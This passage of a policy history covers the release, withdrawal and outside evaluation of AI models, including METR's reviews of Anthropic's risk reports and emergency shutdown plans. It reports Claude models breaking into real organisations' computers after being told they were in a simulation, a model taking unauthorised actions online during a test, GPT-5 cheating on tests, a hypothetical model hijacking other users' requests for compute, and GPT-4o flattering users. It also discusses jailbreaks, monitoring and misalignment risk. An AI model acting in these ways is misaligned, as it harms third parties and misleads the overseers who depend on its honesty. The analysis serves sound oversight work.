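The LLaMA leak added to the debate about whether developers should release weights at all. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They wrote that release has no "undo" function and that people who want to exploit a flaw have a strong incentive to keep the uncorrected version. Users can also fine-tune a model to give it new abilities, so tests before release don't establish the limits of what it could eventually do.

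Defenders of open release often reply that openness has made ordinary software safer, because more people look for faults and fix them. Seger and colleagues agreed that openness had so far done much more good than harm, in AI and other software, but they expected the balance to shift towards attackers as models became more capable. Finding out why a model behaves dangerously takes far longer than finding a typical software bug. The fix is seldom simple, and it may never reach the copies and altered versions in circulation.

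They did not want to ban open models. They thought that models in 2023 had arguably not reached the level at which the most extreme harms became likely, and that a model too dangerous to publish at first might become safe to publish later, once society had better defences. They advised developers to begin with staged release or structured access, and to test fine-tuned versions as well as the original. They also advised developers that gave copies to selected partners to vet those partners and put a unique mark in each copy. Meta might have been able to use such a mark to identify which recipient leaked LLaMA, but it still could not have recalled the files.

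Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the debate should focus less on whether a model can do something harmful than on its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people can already do with existing technology. They propose six steps for estimating this. An assessor names a specific threat, describes how serious it already is without open models, and lists the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

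In their letter, the senators gave an example in which ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a person's son who needed money, while LLaMA wrote one. Fraudsters have long written such notes themselves, so to judge the harm from the leak, an assessor would want to know whether LLaMA let them reach more victims or fool more of them, and whether banks and email filters could keep up. The comparison between the two chatbots doesn't answer those questions.

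Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found the existing research insufficient to measure the marginal risk of open models. Some studies that seemed to contradict each other had examined different steps of the framework. Kapoor and colleagues also described the benefits of openness, including competition, transparency and a wider spread of decision-making power.

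Both groups agreed that the evidence was poor but drew different conclusions. Seger and colleagues treat the poor evidence as a reason to wait, because a developer can publish next year what it withholds now but can't withdraw what it has already published. Supporters of openness answer that waiting also has drawbacks, and that some of the benefits of openness come from the same feature that prevents recall. Basdevant and colleagues list independence from a single supplier and the ability to run a model privately on one's own machines among the reasons for openness.

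Marginal risk is the better guide to whether a particular release will do harm. Its weakness, already visible in GPT-2's staged release, is that every published model becomes part of what is "already available" when the next developer makes its comparison. The case for caution is strongest if other developers hold back too, and OpenAI found with GPT-2 that they may not.

Since 2024, more capable models have made the marginal risk of releasing weights harder to doubt than it was for models that wrote scam letters. If Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted in April 2026, attackers would have gained hacking skills that no earlier model offered them. The older comparisons of open models with web searches and human fraudsters are of little help in judging such a release.

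### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first such release since GPT-2. Users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model and train it further. OpenAI's researchers did both to the larger model to estimate how dangerous it would be in an attacker's hands. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) calls this procedure malicious fine-tuning.

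They trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, rewarding better answers and letting it browse the web. They also trained it to hack using "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a test system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They then compared the trained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open models that anyone could already download.

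The altered model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of risk in both areas. In biology it slightly outperformed existing open models but did not advance the frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

The procedure combined the two positions in the earlier debate. OpenAI tested what a hostile user might turn the model into, as Seger and colleagues had advised, and compared the result with what was already available, as Kapoor and colleagues had advised. But the tests measured only what one team could get out of the model with 2025 methods. If somebody later finds a better way to train it, OpenAI can repeat the tests but can't withdraw the weights in response.

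### What the open–closed lag does to withdrawal

Withdrawing a hosted model can matter only until a rival publishes something similar. The most recent estimate of this delay, from the British government institute in 2026, is four to seven months for cyber capabilities.

Suppose a company launches a hosted model in January and learns in March that criminals are using it to break into networks. On that estimate, an open model with similar skills will appear between May and August. If the company withdraws its model in March, it keeps those skills from the criminals for another two to five months. If it waits until June, it gains two months at most, and possibly nothing, because an equivalent may already be available for download. The lag is measured from when the closed model reaches a new level of ability, however long the company takes to notice the problem.

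Two to five months can still help a great deal, since software companies may be able to fix the flaws the model was finding. The estimate is only a rough guide to any single case, because it covers one field and open models may take longer to match a particular skill than to catch up on tests in general. Running a very large model also takes expensive hardware, which will stop some criminals for longer.

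A business that loses access to a hosted model can fall back on an open model that is some months behind, as some users did when Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026. As open models improve, withdrawing a hosted model therefore disrupts its legitimate users less, but it also does less to hinder people who misuse it.

The lag lasts only as long as developers keep publishing strong models, and the best open-weight models now come from China. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps and APIs. It also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers. Future open-source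 exports would need a licence, which exporters could get through a simplified procedure. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

Because of the exemption, Chinese officials will not have to recall files that people around the world have already saved, which Meta and Microsoft tried and failed to do. The controls would apply only to models that nobody has published yet. If the licences are quick and easy to get, little will change. If officials refuse them or take months to decide, open models could fall further behind, and companies elsewhere would have longer to withdraw a dangerous hosted model before anyone could download an equally capable one.

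## 2020 to 2026: access for outside researchers and evaluators

Anyone with the right hardware can study an open-weight model without asking its developer. To study a hosted model, researchers need the developer's cooperation, and often more access than ordinary customers get. So do evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and check companies' safety claims. In 2020 OpenAI let a few academics use GPT-3. By October 2026 Anthropic had given six outside evaluators company laptops and office space, though it could still withdraw that access.

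### What an ordinary account leaves out

With an ordinary API account, a researcher can do little more than send prompts and read the answers, which computer scientists call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors also need white-box access, which lets them examine and alter the numbers inside a model. The paper also called for auditors to see documents, training data and the company's own test results.

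If a model refuses every request for help with a weapon, an auditor who can only send prompts can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding knowledge that a jailbreak might later extract. The auditor could find out by training the model to stop refusing, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss, or by using a version without safeguards. Evaluators of hacking skills usually get such a version, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

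Evaluators also want to read a model's reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Developers often hide some or all of this text from customers. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI showed the model's reasoning to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of the reasoning exposed many cases of cheating on tests. The review also helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not doing badly on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the evaluation results weren't misleading.

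Academic researchers need a model that stays the same from one experiment to the next. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) says outsiders should be able to study older versions of models, and notes that companies often make these unavailable. It also calls for access to the base model, the version that exists before a developer trains it to behave as an assistant. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators need enough time, since even full access is of limited use to someone who has only a few days.

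Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager interviewed AI researchers for *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (2023) and found that the access they needed varied greatly by field. They proposed "research APIs", which would give each project only the access it needed while the developer kept the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it tests the system as it would behave in practice and carries less risk than deeper access. Researchers still disagree about which audits need more. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found that existing APIs were still too shallow and inflexible for much research, and that nobody had settled how to deepen access without making models easier to steal or misuse.

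Researchers who test safeguards also need legal protection. Someone writing jailbreaks to find weaknesses looks much like someone writing them to get a bomb recipe, and may break the same terms of service. The company could suspend the researcher's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asked developers to promise not to suspend or sue people doing safety research in good faith, including those no company had invited. Since then, the largest advances in access have gone to a handful of organisations that the developers chose, and have done little for uninvited critics.

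### Researcher programmes and the end of Codex

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) cites GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B as early models with access programmes for researchers. OpenAI could end a researcher's access to GPT-3 by closing their account. Meta had given researchers copies of OPT-175B, so it could not withdraw access in the same way.

Solaiman and colleagues pointed out that applicants to such programmes are hard to vet properly, and that a company which admits people only from its priority fields may miss contributions it did not foresee. Longpre and colleagues thought the programmes were too small, too poorly funded and too dependent on the companies to replace independent research.

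Researchers learned how fragile their access was in March 2023, when OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would stop supporting Codex. The model was a version of GPT-3 trained further to write software, and it had been free through the API since 2021. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer-science papers with Codex in their abstracts, and described this as probably an undercount.

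OpenAI told Codex users to switch to GPT-3.5, which was worse at some tasks. Switching did not help researchers check earlier studies, because if GPT-3.5 gave a different result, they could not tell whether the original paper was wrong or the two models differed. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called the short notice a strategic mistake because it shook confidence in OpenAI just as competition was increasing.

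OpenAI partly reversed the decision after researchers complained. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had not realised how much people liked Codex and would keep supporting it for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. Researchers now had to apply for access through a form. AI Snake Oil criticised OpenAI for not explaining who counted as a researcher or how long approval would take, and for offering access only "for a limited period of time". Businesses that had built products on Codex were not eligible.

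OpenAI was still running the main Codex model on 2 June 2023, more than two months after the planned shutdown. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records that the model failed for 15 minutes that afternoon. OpenAI could bring Codex back quickly because it had kept the weights and still had the computers to run them. Any developer that keeps a retired model's weights can do the same if it is willing to pay for the hardware.

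GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the same problem as Codex. In 2023 OpenAI kept fixed versions of them for only three months, and peer review often takes longer. AI Snake Oil recommended open models such as BLOOM for research that others would need to repeat. A researcher who saves an open model's file can rerun the experiment years later.

Kembery and Reed later proposed that developers commit in advance to conditions for granting or revoking each kind of access, and look for ways to ease the burden on people who lose it. Such a commitment might have given Codex's users months to finish their experiments. Companies that build products on a model face similar problems when its developer retires it.

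### Testing before release

A developer can change course most easily when a model is tested before release, because no customer depends on it yet. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025), carry out such tests. In August 2024 the US institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive their major new models before and after release.

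These tests can do harm. The British institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test without the usual cyber safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The institute disclosed this on 4 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic had disclosed three other incidents a few days earlier. In tests built by an outside partner, Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. The partner's system was connected to the internet by mistake, and the models broke into real organisations' computers. Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some. In August it discovered a fourth incident while collecting transcripts to share with METR for an outside review. Anthropic then searched roughly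 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, sometimes for months, and testing each model just ahead of its release also misses this use. This is one argument for reviewing a whole company periodically instead of assessing one release at a time, the approach METR (2026) favours in its June progress report.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety claims

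In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR (2025) reviewed the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, received written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It agreed that the risk was low. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic showed METR (2026) five passages it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

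METR extended this work to four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies would escape control. METR could test internal models and read their reasoning. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the non-public evidence that METR could publish.

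Anthropic published its next full risk report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August 2026, covering its models up to 15 July. In the section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, Anthropic argued that the models probably could not do much serious harm in secret, that they were unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, and that monitoring and other defences would probably limit the damage if they did. It concluded that the overall risk was low.

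*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the interviews METR had conducted a year earlier, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

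METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This reassurance is temporary, since each new model is likely to be more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

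The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version could not have known why METR thought this.

Anthropic had also asked its own model, Mythos 5, to read internal documents and assess how honest the report was. The review found the report mostly candid but criticised it for leaving out the most informative incident, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Anthropic accepted the criticism and published it. The criticism fits METR's finding that the public version omitted important evidence, though a company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer.

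METR published its review more than three months after the report's coverage ended, too late to affect the release of the models it covered. The review could still influence how Anthropic monitored its next models.

### From reading reports to working inside

On 15 October, five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced much deeper access for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings but kept the right to make narrowly defined redactions.

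METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, with different terms for publication.

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, used by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Information for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Intermediate | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public |
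| Employee-like, used by METR | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Similar terms to the intermediate tier |

OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could work secretly against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo can see selected unreleased models, training data and flagged behaviour, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but it may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable.

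Apollo accepted the unusual condition that it cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but considers the terms weaker than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

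METR's first study under its deeper access to Anthropic, from August to October, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Such a speedup could produce dangerous abilities before anyone had prepared for them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a more serious disagreement than it could easily have reached from the public report.

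METR could not show readers much of its evidence. A METR statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that Anthropic cut some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. A German translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives Anthropic's explanation that the missing material could have helped other AI developers. In the same translation, METR admitted that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

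### How freely evaluators can criticise

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), by SE Gyges, argues that it is not. METR had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. METR does not take cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. Some of its staff are friends with people at the companies. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and METR's staff know this. Gyges contrasts this arrangement with banking, where inspectors work for the government and a bank cannot send them away.

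METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the argument relied on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of newer evidence, but said that the report did not support it. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access.

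This is good evidence that an evaluator can dispute a company's methods and stay welcome, but weaker evidence that it could stay welcome after more damaging findings. METR agreed in May, October and November that the risk of a catastrophe was low, so Anthropic has not yet had to decide how to treat an evaluator that wants a profitable model switched off.

Hiring by AI companies may also shrink the pool of independent critics. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim describes how the companies are hiring many of the academics and policy experts who might otherwise scrutinise them. Anthropic paid an entry-level research economist nearly three times what a typical American professor of economics, philosophy or political science earned. Many experts also join because they can learn more about frontier models inside a company than outside.

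Developers have reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information would help attackers, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Evaluators also take up employees' time and need computing power that the company could sell to customers.

Adding evaluators adds places from which information could leak, and an organisation that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit, as METR (2026) disclosed. In May others tried and failed to reach its internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information.

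Developers' own security also fails. For 11 months until April 2026, a setting that Anthropic had intended only for its own staff switched off the filters against biological weapons on platforms used by about 50,000 contractors. It also switched off the logs, so Anthropic's monitoring systems detected nothing. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* adds that several contractors separately obtained a key to models including Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found no clearly malicious use. Access for six vetted METR employees adds little risk compared with this exposure.

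Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the same facts can matter to both a competitor and an evaluator. For example, details of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help a rival, but they are also the best evidence of how soon its models might become dangerous. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, before Anthropic became more flexible. Evaluators can now say when a redaction matters, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

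In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that even a trustworthy evaluator's verdict is not enough, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor can check a company's figures against established rules, but AI researchers outside the evaluator need to see the evidence before they can work out what the rules should be. This objection would apply even if METR were as independent as SE Gyges would like, and the redactions in November support it.

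If Anthropic ended METR's access, the evaluators would still remember what they had seen, just as a user who loses an account keeps the answers already received. But they could not check whether their findings still held for the next model. Because models change every few months, knowledge from an evaluation goes out of date much faster than a stolen password list or a saved set of weights.

### What companies will have to do

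For now, most evaluators' access depends on companies' promises. Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House set a deadline of 31 December for hiring them, Reuters reported. OpenAI already presents its November agreements as meeting the commitment, which suggests that a company can comply while choosing its own evaluators and negotiating what they may see.

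Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that the code requires signatories to give evaluators adequate resources. Evaluators and companies can still disagree about whether "adequate resources" means a few weeks with an API or months with the unfiltered model and its training records.

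American states have begun to go further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A developer that falls out with one auditor will then still need another for the next year's audit. In June 2026, Google called for government-overseen audits, which would address part of SE Gyges's complaint.

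## 2023 to 2025: emergency plans for restricting a model already in use

An outside evaluator can warn that a model is dangerous, but only its operator can restrict it. In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described how a developer could prepare to do so. They took much of the plan from cybersecurity, where companies expect some attacks to succeed and rehearse their response.

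The paper leaves out models with published weights, such as BLOOM and Llama 2, because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". According to an appendix, though, cloud companies could enforce some restrictions, because most large-scale use of AI runs in their data centres. A cloud company could cut off a customer running a dangerous open model there if someone could trace the harm to that customer.

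### From blocking one user to a full shutdown

The narrowest corrections apply to particular users, whom a developer can block by internet address, location or verified identity. In 2023, OpenAI blocked access from Italy during a dispute with the country's privacy regulator. People who reach a model through another company's app are harder to identify, so the developer may need that company to check its customers and share what it learns.

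A developer can also limit how often people use a model. In a scenario that O'Brien and colleagues invented, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts after a long period of safe use. The model itself does not change, but the higher limit makes autonomous agents practical, where previously they stalled a few minutes into each hour. Journalists then discover that opposition forces are using these agents to destabilise a small country's government, while other agents are stealing trade secrets about American computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It needs several months to identify the culprits and improve its tracking before it can raise the limit again.

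Restricting capabilities and features leaves people with a weaker model. The developer might shorten the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, so that the model loses track of long tasks. The developer might also block answers that look like malware or the genome of a virus, or stop customers from fine-tuning the model. It can also train the model not to help design pathogens, although this may steer the model away from dangerous answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

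A developer can also restrict what the model is used for, by forbidding uses in which a failure could cause serious harm, such as driving a car, or by stopping the model from browsing the web and operating other software. Forbidding a use works only if the developer knows what its customers are doing.

Shutdowns also vary in severity. The developer can take a model off the market, cut power to the computers running it, destroy the weights, or keep the model offline until independent reviewers approve its return. A second scenario shows why a company might have to cut off everyone. The weights of one company's model leak, and people use that model to write prompts that defeat the filters on another company's stronger, hosted model. The hosted model begins to give out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. Its developer considers keeping approved customers connected,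 but the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts, so it removes all access even though its own model's weights are still secure.

### Preparing, monitoring, acting and recovering

A developer prepares by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger which response. If somebody demonstrably used a model to design a new pathogen, for example, the developer might call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation. The developer also has to decide who may give the order. One precedent is Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line could pull to stop the line. Some responses have to be automatic because people would be too slow. In 2012, for example, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour.

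During monitoring, the developer keeps testing the deployed model, scans prompts and answers for signs of danger, and follows complaints and news reports. Staff then separate real incidents from false alarms. Too many false alarms lead them to ignore real incidents, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown.

When the developer acts, it first tries to contain the harm. It can close the account of the person designing the pathogen, but this achieves little if that person has already circulated the design. It can still restrict other users who might try the same thing while it works on the underlying fault, perhaps by retraining the model. It also immediately contacts customers in critical services so that they can switch to a backup.

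Recovery includes testing the repair, ideally with outside experts, and finding out why earlier checks missed the problem. The developer may owe customers refunds or credits. A developer that cannot fix the model reliably should not bring it back.

A third scenario follows an incident through these stages. A user has asked a copy of a hosted model to develop a universal antiviral. Between one and two in the morning, the copy starts hijacking other customers' requests to gain more computing power. About 15% of answers now have nothing to do with the question, rising to 30% over the next hour. People see only about a tenth of these answers, because the rest go straight into other software. An automatic limit cuts off all but essential users when 3% of answers are marked unsatisfactory.

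That alarm would be slow. If the 3% is a share of all answers, it goes off only when about 30% are wrong and everyone who sees a wrong one reports it. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that somebody hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader follows the company's written plan and shuts the model down. The company later discovers that the model itself was responsible. It does not replace the model with an earlier version, because that version might have the same tendency.

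### Why developers hesitate

A shutdown can break customers' products, and some of those customers will move to a competitor. The developer loses revenue and some of its reputation for reliability. If its contracts guarantee a minimum uptime, it may also face legal claims or pressure to switch a dangerous model back on.

Competition makes this worse, because a cautious company bears these losses while a less cautious one keeps its model running and gains the customers. If both models have the same flaw, the withdrawal may do little more than shift the danger to the less cautious company.

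Developers may also be unsure whether the danger is real. Catastrophic risks from AI have few precedents, and skilled attackers can avoid detection by spreading their activity over a long period. Some harms, such as an industry becoming more fragile as it loses its skilled workers, may never look like an incident. O'Brien and colleagues were unsure whether withdrawing a model would help in such cases. Shutting down a model over a false alarm hurts the company immediately, while waiting may turn out to do no harm.

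The ability to withdraw a model could encourage carelessness, since a company in a hurry may launch too early and count on fixing problems later. O'Brien and colleagues found evidence of companies delaying models for safety tests and of companies rushing them out. They considered prevention better than any emergency plan.

They mainly recommended that developers keep control of access to their models. A partner that holds a copy of the weights should have to follow the developer's decisions to restrict the model. Developers should warn customers, in contracts and in public, that access may be cut, and should exempt emergencies from availability guarantees. Customers in critical fields should keep a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Each developer also needs a team responsible for the plan and a way to warn governments and competitors quickly. To reduce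 the financial penalty for caution, companies could share their losses through a mutual fund like those shipowners use.

The contract terms would protect developers better than they protect customers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that a customer might agree to keep a backup and then build an inadequate one. For example, the hypothetical hospital that moved its typists to other work could sign a contract requiring a backup and still have nobody to write its letters if it lost access to the model.

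### What three companies promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies. These policies typically describe levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each level. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from 17 April 2026. All three companies make firmer promises about models they have not yet launched than about models already in use.

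| Company | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In two situations, "we will delay AI development and deployment" | In other cases, it would "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" |
| OpenAI | Highly capable models need sufficient safeguards "before they are deployed" | If safeguards are not working, it will "review the sufficiency of our safeguards" |
| Google DeepMind | Models at a listed capability level launch "only after" an internal body accepts the remaining risk | Safeguards and risk assessments "may be updated" |

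Anthropic's promise to delay covers only models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It applies if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. "Pausing deployment" could include switching off a model already in use, but Anthropic promises only to consider pausing, and the policy contains no duty to withdraw a deployed model.

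Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons. It must also publish a report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its deployed models justify their risks. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide how to respond to the report.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* restricted even the storage of a model, which had to be far enough below the next danger threshold or have the stronger safeguards that the threshold required. Anthropic now says it cannot promise to meet its strictest recommendations alone, because if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. O'Brien and colleagues had described this competitive problem in 2023. Anthropic revised the policy in July 2026, the month after Claude Fable 5 went offline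 worldwide, but none of the five changes it listed concerned withdrawal.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to stop developing a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework requires less if a deployed model's safeguards fail. OpenAI must then check the evidence and review the safeguards, but it need not restrict the model while it does so. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company was still using the framework on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed a model as Critical for the first time, for its hacking ability.

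In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules. Under the framework, a model whose remaining risk is too high "is not deployed" without further safeguards. For models already in use, OpenAI has response teams that "mitigate and contain incidents" if necessary. Containing an incident could well mean restricting a model, but the passage leaves the choice of measures to OpenAI.

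Google DeepMind reviews models before and after launch, and sends important changes in its safety case back to the internal body that approved the launch. If a model with a critical capability poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments. The approval rule can reasonably be read to mean that a model must be withdrawn if its risk becomes unacceptable, because it no longer meets the conditions for deployment, but this is not explicit in the passages on what happens after launch.

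The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses fairly little concern about misuse of models behind an API, arguing that small-scale misuse will probably come first and that the developer can then withdraw the model. This is plausible for crimes such as fraud, which criminals repeat and scale up. It is less reassuring for pathogens, because the first serious misuse could be catastrophic. The argument also assumes that the company will withdraw the model, but the three frameworks largely leave that decision to the company's judgement at the moment when it has most to lose.

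One argument for this flexibility is that a rigid rule could force a company to cut off hospitals over a false alarm. But a developer could avoid that by committing to graduated steps, such as moving most users to an older model while it investigates. O'Brien and colleagues had already suggested this kind of trigger.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI began to withdraw a faulty model update thirteen days after publishing its *Preparedness Framework*. It had released the update, a new version of ChatGPT's then default model, GPT-4o, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It could also encourage their anger or support impulsive decisions.

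*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong. The update had done well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the good results. It later suspected that one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

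Users noticed the fault almost at once and posted examples online. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from their complaints and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem while it prepared a fuller correction. On Monday 28 April, three days after completing the release, it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI moved users gradually to keep the service stable.

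The sequence resembles the plan from 2023. Users' reports exposed the fault, a quick change contained it, and the rollback removed it. But the new *Preparedness Framework* did not require OpenAI to act. Its main categories covered only biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself, and it defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Flattery was outside those categories and did not meet that definition. OpenAI withdrew the update because users disliked it and because it could harm people who came to ChatGPT for emotional support.

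Replacing the update was easy mainly because OpenAI still had a good substitute. As with Codex, it had kept the weights of the previous version, which had been serving the same users only days earlier. That version worked through the same app, so nobody had to rewrite software or learn anything new. Few people could have come to depend on the update so quickly, and OpenAI lost no paid service by removing it. When OpenAI later retired GPT-4o altogether, users who had grown attached to it over many months protested.

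The old version also did not have the fault that OpenAI wanted to remove. Restoring the previous version would not help a company that discovered a dangerous ability shared by all its recent models, as in the antiviral scenario. The company would have to restore a much older model or offer none, and customers would lose abilities they had relied on for more than a few days.

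## 2023 to 2026: retired models and customers cut off by their provider

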